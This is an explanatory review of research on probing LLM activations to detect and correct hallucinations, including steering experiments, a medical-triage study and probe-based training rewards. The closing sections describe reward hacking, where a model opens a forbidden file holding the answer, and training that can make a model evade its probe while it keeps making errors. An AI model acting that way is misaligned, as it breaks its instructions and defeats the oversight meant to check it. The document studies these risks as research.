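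For associated hallucinations, popularity and the answer's probability were no better than chance at detecting errors. The model was typically as confident in these hallucinations as in its correct answers. The best probe still reached 0.69 with Llama and 0.63 with Mistral, so it detected a weak signal that neither uncertainty nor popularity explains. This signal could reflect a representation of truth, but it is far weaker than the scores for all errors together suggest.

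The contrast is partly due to how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They selected associated hallucinations for a strong influence of the subject, which correct answers also typically show, so the two were bound to look somewhat similar. They acknowledge this for their attention measurements. As a separate check, they disrupted the activations of the subject's name and of the last token, and found that both mattered about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. The cut-off between the groups is still somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers also fall below the average that defines it.

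The choice of activation may have made these errors look harder to detect than they are. Cheang and colleagues focus on activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer itself. The Volvo example shows that a probe can sometimes detect a confident mistake. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because the name B58 is associated with BMW, but the probe gave it a score of only 0.024.

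Other results suggest that consistent errors are hard to detect. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These scores measure how well a probe can sort questions by type, not how many errors of each type it would catch. But they fit with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that their probe separated hesitant errors from confident ones no better than entropy did.

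Labelling individual entities can also miss false relations between real entities. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago are both real, but "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is false. Obeso and colleagues note that many factual errors are of this kind, with no single made-up entity to detect. Their annotator sometimes marked a whole phrase instead, so the probes learned from some of these errors, but the method isn't designed for them.

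How often a probe misses confident errors depends on what people ask about. In Cheang and colleagues' dataset, which contains many obscure subjects, associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors. They accounted for about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. A detector tested mainly on obscure facts may therefore perform worse for users who ask about well-known people and places.

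## From detecting an error to correcting it

A detector can flag a wrong answer without supplying the right one. But if a direction in a model's activations indicates errors, steering along it might turn wrong answers into right ones. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical triage, where missing a hazard can be dangerous.

### Missed hazards in medical messages

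The researchers gave two models 400 short cases and asked whether each described a hazard and, if so, what to do about it. A physician wrote half the cases, which included overdoses, drug interactions and allergic reactions. The other half were real messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled 144 of the cases as hazards and 256 as benign. The models answered in free text, and a script counted a hazard as caught if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

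Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts whose strengths a user can set. Qwen-2.5-7B is an ordinary general-purpose model. Without steering, Steerling detected 51 hazards (35%) and Qwen detected 65 (45%). A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

Basu and colleagues tried four ways to correct the misses. In Steerling, they reset the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and held the top 20 at their average level in the hazards Qwen had caught. The other two methods, "activation patching" and the "truthfulness separator vector", use almost the same formula at neighbouring layers. Both add the difference between the average activations on caught and missed hazards, so the second vector has no particular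 connection to truth, despite its name.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
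| Qwen: truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

*Effects of steering on hazards, from Basu and colleagues. The Steerling figures cover only the cases that the physician wrote.*

In the best result, the number of hazards Qwen caught rose from 65 to 80 of 144 (45% to 56%), with 19 newly caught and 4 newly missed. It still missed 64 in total. The gain may be overstated, because the vector came from the same 144 hazards used to test it.

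Basu and colleagues' experiments can't establish the "fundamental limitations" in steering that the researchers infer from them. They steered Qwen at only one layer at a time, and the truthfulness vector's net gain was still rising at the highest strength they tried. The autoencoder was trained on only 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active on each token, so fixing the values of 20 of them may have changed very little. Fixing random features had no effect either, which suggests the intervention was too weak to test whether the hazard features matter.

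They also don't report how steering affected the benign cases. Without steering, Qwen raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases. A vector that made it recommend urgent action more often would catch more hazards but also raise more false alarms. If steering caused false alarms in 24% of the remaining 216 benign cases, the same rate at which it corrected missed hazards, it would add about 52 false alarms while catching 15 more hazards.

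### How much more the probe detects

Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between Qwen's internal knowledge and its output, which they calculate by subtracting Qwen's sensitivity (it caught 45.1% of hazards) from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. But these measures aren't comparable, because sensitivity covers only hazards at a single cut-off, while AUROC covers both hazardous and benign cases at all cut-offs. If the probe's cut-off were too high for it ever to raise an alarm, its sensitivity would be zero but its AUROC would still be 98.2%, so this method would show a 98-point gap between the probe and itself.

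Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly and Qwen 70.3% (65 hazards and 216 benign cases), a difference of 26 points.

Some of that difference comes from the script that classified the answers. Qwen often recommended action in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and the script didn't recognise this. With a better script, Qwen's sensitivity rises to 72.9%, or 105 of 144 hazards. The better script therefore counts at least 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards as caught, far more than the 15 gained by steering. Basu and colleagues argue that the flawed script treats steered and unsteered answers alike, so it doesn't bias their comparison. But they also used its classifications to build the steering vectors. Those vectors may partly represent the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's doctor", in which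 case some of the corrections are only changes of wording.

Some of the probe's score may also come from how the dataset was built. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, and 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A rule that labeled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign would be right 80% of the time without assessing any medical risk, and would do better than Qwen. Even at layer 0, before most of the model's processing, a probe had an AUROC of 0.964. Vocabulary and style could therefore explain much of the result.

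### Steering towards truthful answers

An older experiment had more success. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered Meta's LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA. An attention step consists of many parallel units called heads, and they trained a separate probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output x at every step of generation:

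x → x + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length 1 for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, and α is the strength of the shift. They chose α = 15, so the shift was 15 standard deviations along θ.

Li and colleagues scored the answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. Steering raised LLaMA's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Using a prompt with example questions and answers instead raised it to 49.5%. Adding steering to that prompt brought the score to 51.4%, a gain of only about two points.

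The gains were larger in models already trained to follow instructions. Alpaca's combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's from 51.5% to 74.0%. The informative share matters because a model can avoid falsehoods by answering "I have no comment", which LLaMA did more often as the strength increased. Vicuna's truthful share rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but dividing its combined scores by its truthful shares implies that its informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. Most of the improvement was real, but some of the increase in truthfulness came from giving less informative answers.

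TruthfulQA is also a favourable test for steering because it asks about common misconceptions. A model has probably read both the misconception and the correction, so a little steering can be enough to make it choose the correction. The same directions raised LLaMA's accuracy on other datasets, by 1.5 points on trivia and by about 5 points on questions from Google searches. In those tests, the model only had to rank a right answer above a plausible wrong one, without producing the answer itself.

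As in Sadeghi and Becker's later experiments, the best direction for detection was not the best for steering. In a separate comparison on LLaMA, steering along the difference in means scored 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's direction and 31.2% for a random direction. The model scored 30.5% without steering.

Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, target a general tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes how the method automatically extracts a direction from a plain description of a character trait, such as hallucination or flattery. Steering with a negative coefficient suppresses the trait, which could be useful when fine-tuning has made a model more prone to it. The same direction can also flag training examples likely to strengthen the trait.

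In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), persona vectors for four traits changed the behaviour of OLMo-3 models 3 to 10 times as much as random directions or vectors computed from shuffled labels. This is evidence that the vectors' effects don't come only from disturbing the model.

### Why a readable direction may not change the answer

A probe can read information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the later layers raise an alarm only if the first is above 1. Benign cases are at (0, 0), caught hazards at (2, 4) and missed hazards at (0, 4). A probe that reads the second coordinate identifies every hazard. But adding (0, 5) to a missed hazard gives (0, 9), which still raises no alarm because the first coordinate is still 0. The second coordinate is a by-product that reliably accompanies hazards but has no effect on the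 answer.

Adding the difference between caught and missed hazards, (2, 0), moves a missed hazard to (2, 4), where the model raises the alarm. But it also moves a benign case to (2, 0), which triggers a false alarm. In Qwen, the two corresponding directions partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.50 (an angle of 60°). The real case is therefore less extreme than the example, but it could involve the same trade-off.

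The software could avoid these false alarms by steering only when the probe detects a hazard. But in a yes-or-no task like this one or the syllogisms, it could output the probe's result instead of steering.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post about using probes in training, offers several possible reasons why a model might not use information it represents. The model may not be confident that the task calls for facts, since people also ask it to write fiction. Its training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking facts was too expensive. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may be poorly connected to the parts that produce the answer. If the problem is uncertainty about the task, steering or a clearer prompt could help, as when a one-line request for accuracy corrected some errors in the tests by Simhi and colleagues. If the problem is a poor connection,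 the model might need further training.

None of this helps when the fact is missing from the model. A "truthful" vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the name of a particular person's spouse or the year of a battle. Detecting an error is enough to correct it only when there are two possible answers, because ruling out one answer to an open question still leaves thousands.

### Warning, abstaining, looking up and resampling

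A detector can still be useful if another process handles the errors it finds. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. These rates are close to those of the LoRA probes that Obeso and colleagues tested on long answers. The detector flags 28 of the 40 wrong answers, misses the other 12, and also flags 6 right ones.

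The simplest use is to warn the user. Basu and colleagues suggest a similar use in triage, where the probe selects cases for a person to review. In the example, 28 of the 34 warnings would be justified. But users may trust the other 66 answers too much, since the 12 errors among them are likely to include many of the confident errors that probes detect poorly.

If the model instead declines to answer the flagged questions, it gives 66 answers, of which 54 (82%) are right. Its answers are now more reliable, but it gives six fewer correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c, the model should answer only when

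P(wrong) < 1 / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the system should abstain whenever the probability of an error is above 20%. This rule requires a calibrated detector, meaning that about 20% of the answers it scores at 0.2 are wrong. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration. Steering can also make a model abstain. For example, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma refuse to answer. But a simple rule in the software is easier to control.

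Looking up a source can provide a fact that the model lacks. If the model answers 90% of the flagged questions correctly once it has a source, its total rises from 60 correct answers to about 85. Looking up all 100 questions at the same success rate would give 90 correct answers, but would take almost three times as many searches. A probe that reads the end of the question can trigger the search before the model starts to answer. Probes that read the answer are usually more accurate, but the model has to write an answer before revising it. Retrieval also introduces a new kind of error, because the model can misreport the passage it finds. The detectors that Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared on RAGTruth didn't reliably catch such errors.

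Resampling has the model generate several answers and keeps the one with the best score. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, 32 independent samples have an 81% chance of including a correct answer, which a perfect detector would then select. Real detectors will sometimes select a wrong answer, and resampling can't help if the model never produces the correct one. Resampling is therefore suited to questions where the model has learned the fact but rarely gives it, while retrieval is suited to questions where the model hasn't learned the fact.

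### Probe scores as training rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models, combined several of these uses. They also used the probes' scores to train the model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, check claims in Gemma's long answers with web searches, and used the results to train the probes.

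The procedure uses four probes. The first marks factual claims as Gemma writes, and the second estimates the probability that each is a hallucination. If that probability exceeds a cut-off, the software prompts Gemma in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct the claim. The third probe grades retractions, and the fourth grades corrections. During reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, the reward is this grade multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

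Gemma's hallucinations fell by 58% with no marked change on standard benchmarks, but most of the reduction came from checks the software makes while Gemma is answering. Without these checks, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Another 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the text as Gemma wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. Much of this 35-point gain doesn't depend on training, since the same kind of checking reduced hallucinations by 25 points in the original Gemma. The last 13 points came from repairing individual claims.

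The probes caught 56 of every 100 hallucinations, but Gemma correctly replaced only about 12 of those 56 false claims. It retracted about 20 and failed to deal properly with about 24, even though the software chose the best of 32 responses for each. The training had aimed for a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions. Retracting is easier because Gemma only has to admit that a claim may be wrong, without supplying a better one.

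The probes were also better than Gemma at choosing among 256 attempts to repair the same hallucination. Their choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. As in other comparisons, only the probes had learned from labelled examples. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final results, so the probes and the model may have learned some of its mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked samples of its judgments by hand to reduce this risk.

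### Whether training spoils the probe

Training a model to get a good score from a probe can make the probe unreliable. Suppose a probe detects hallucinations from the first coordinate of an activation, and a typical hallucination has the activation (3, 1). Training is meant to reduce hallucinations, but it could instead move that activation to (0, 3). The probe's score would fall from 3 to 0 while the model kept making the same false statements. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

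Goodfire runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the trained model writes, so changing the trained model's activations can't improve the score unless it also changes the text. The model could still learn to write false statements that score well, but Prasad and colleagues found that it learned the intended behaviour more easily. After training, the reward probes selected good repairs about as well using the trained model's activations as using the original's. The researchers tested this in only one training run and acknowledge that the protection might fail with more training.

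Fel, Kowal and colleagues tested the objection more directly, using cheating instead of hallucination, in Goodfire's November 2026 paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles and told it not to open a file containing the target number. With ordinary rewards, it soon opened the file every time. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated the cheating, and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly.

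The original probe's accuracy after training depended on how training used its score. When training could adjust the model's activations directly to lower the score, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance. When the score affected only the reward, balanced accuracy fell to 0.87–0.90. In both cases, a new linear probe trained on the altered activations reached 0.97–0.98, so the activations still contained the information needed to separate the two classes.

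Even Goodfire's safer methods therefore don't guarantee that the original probe will work as well as before. A developer would need to keep labelled examples and retrain the probe regularly. Fel and colleagues also tested the probes on text from the original model, so their results show that the trained model still represents the old way of cheating, but not that a probe would recognise a new one learned during training.
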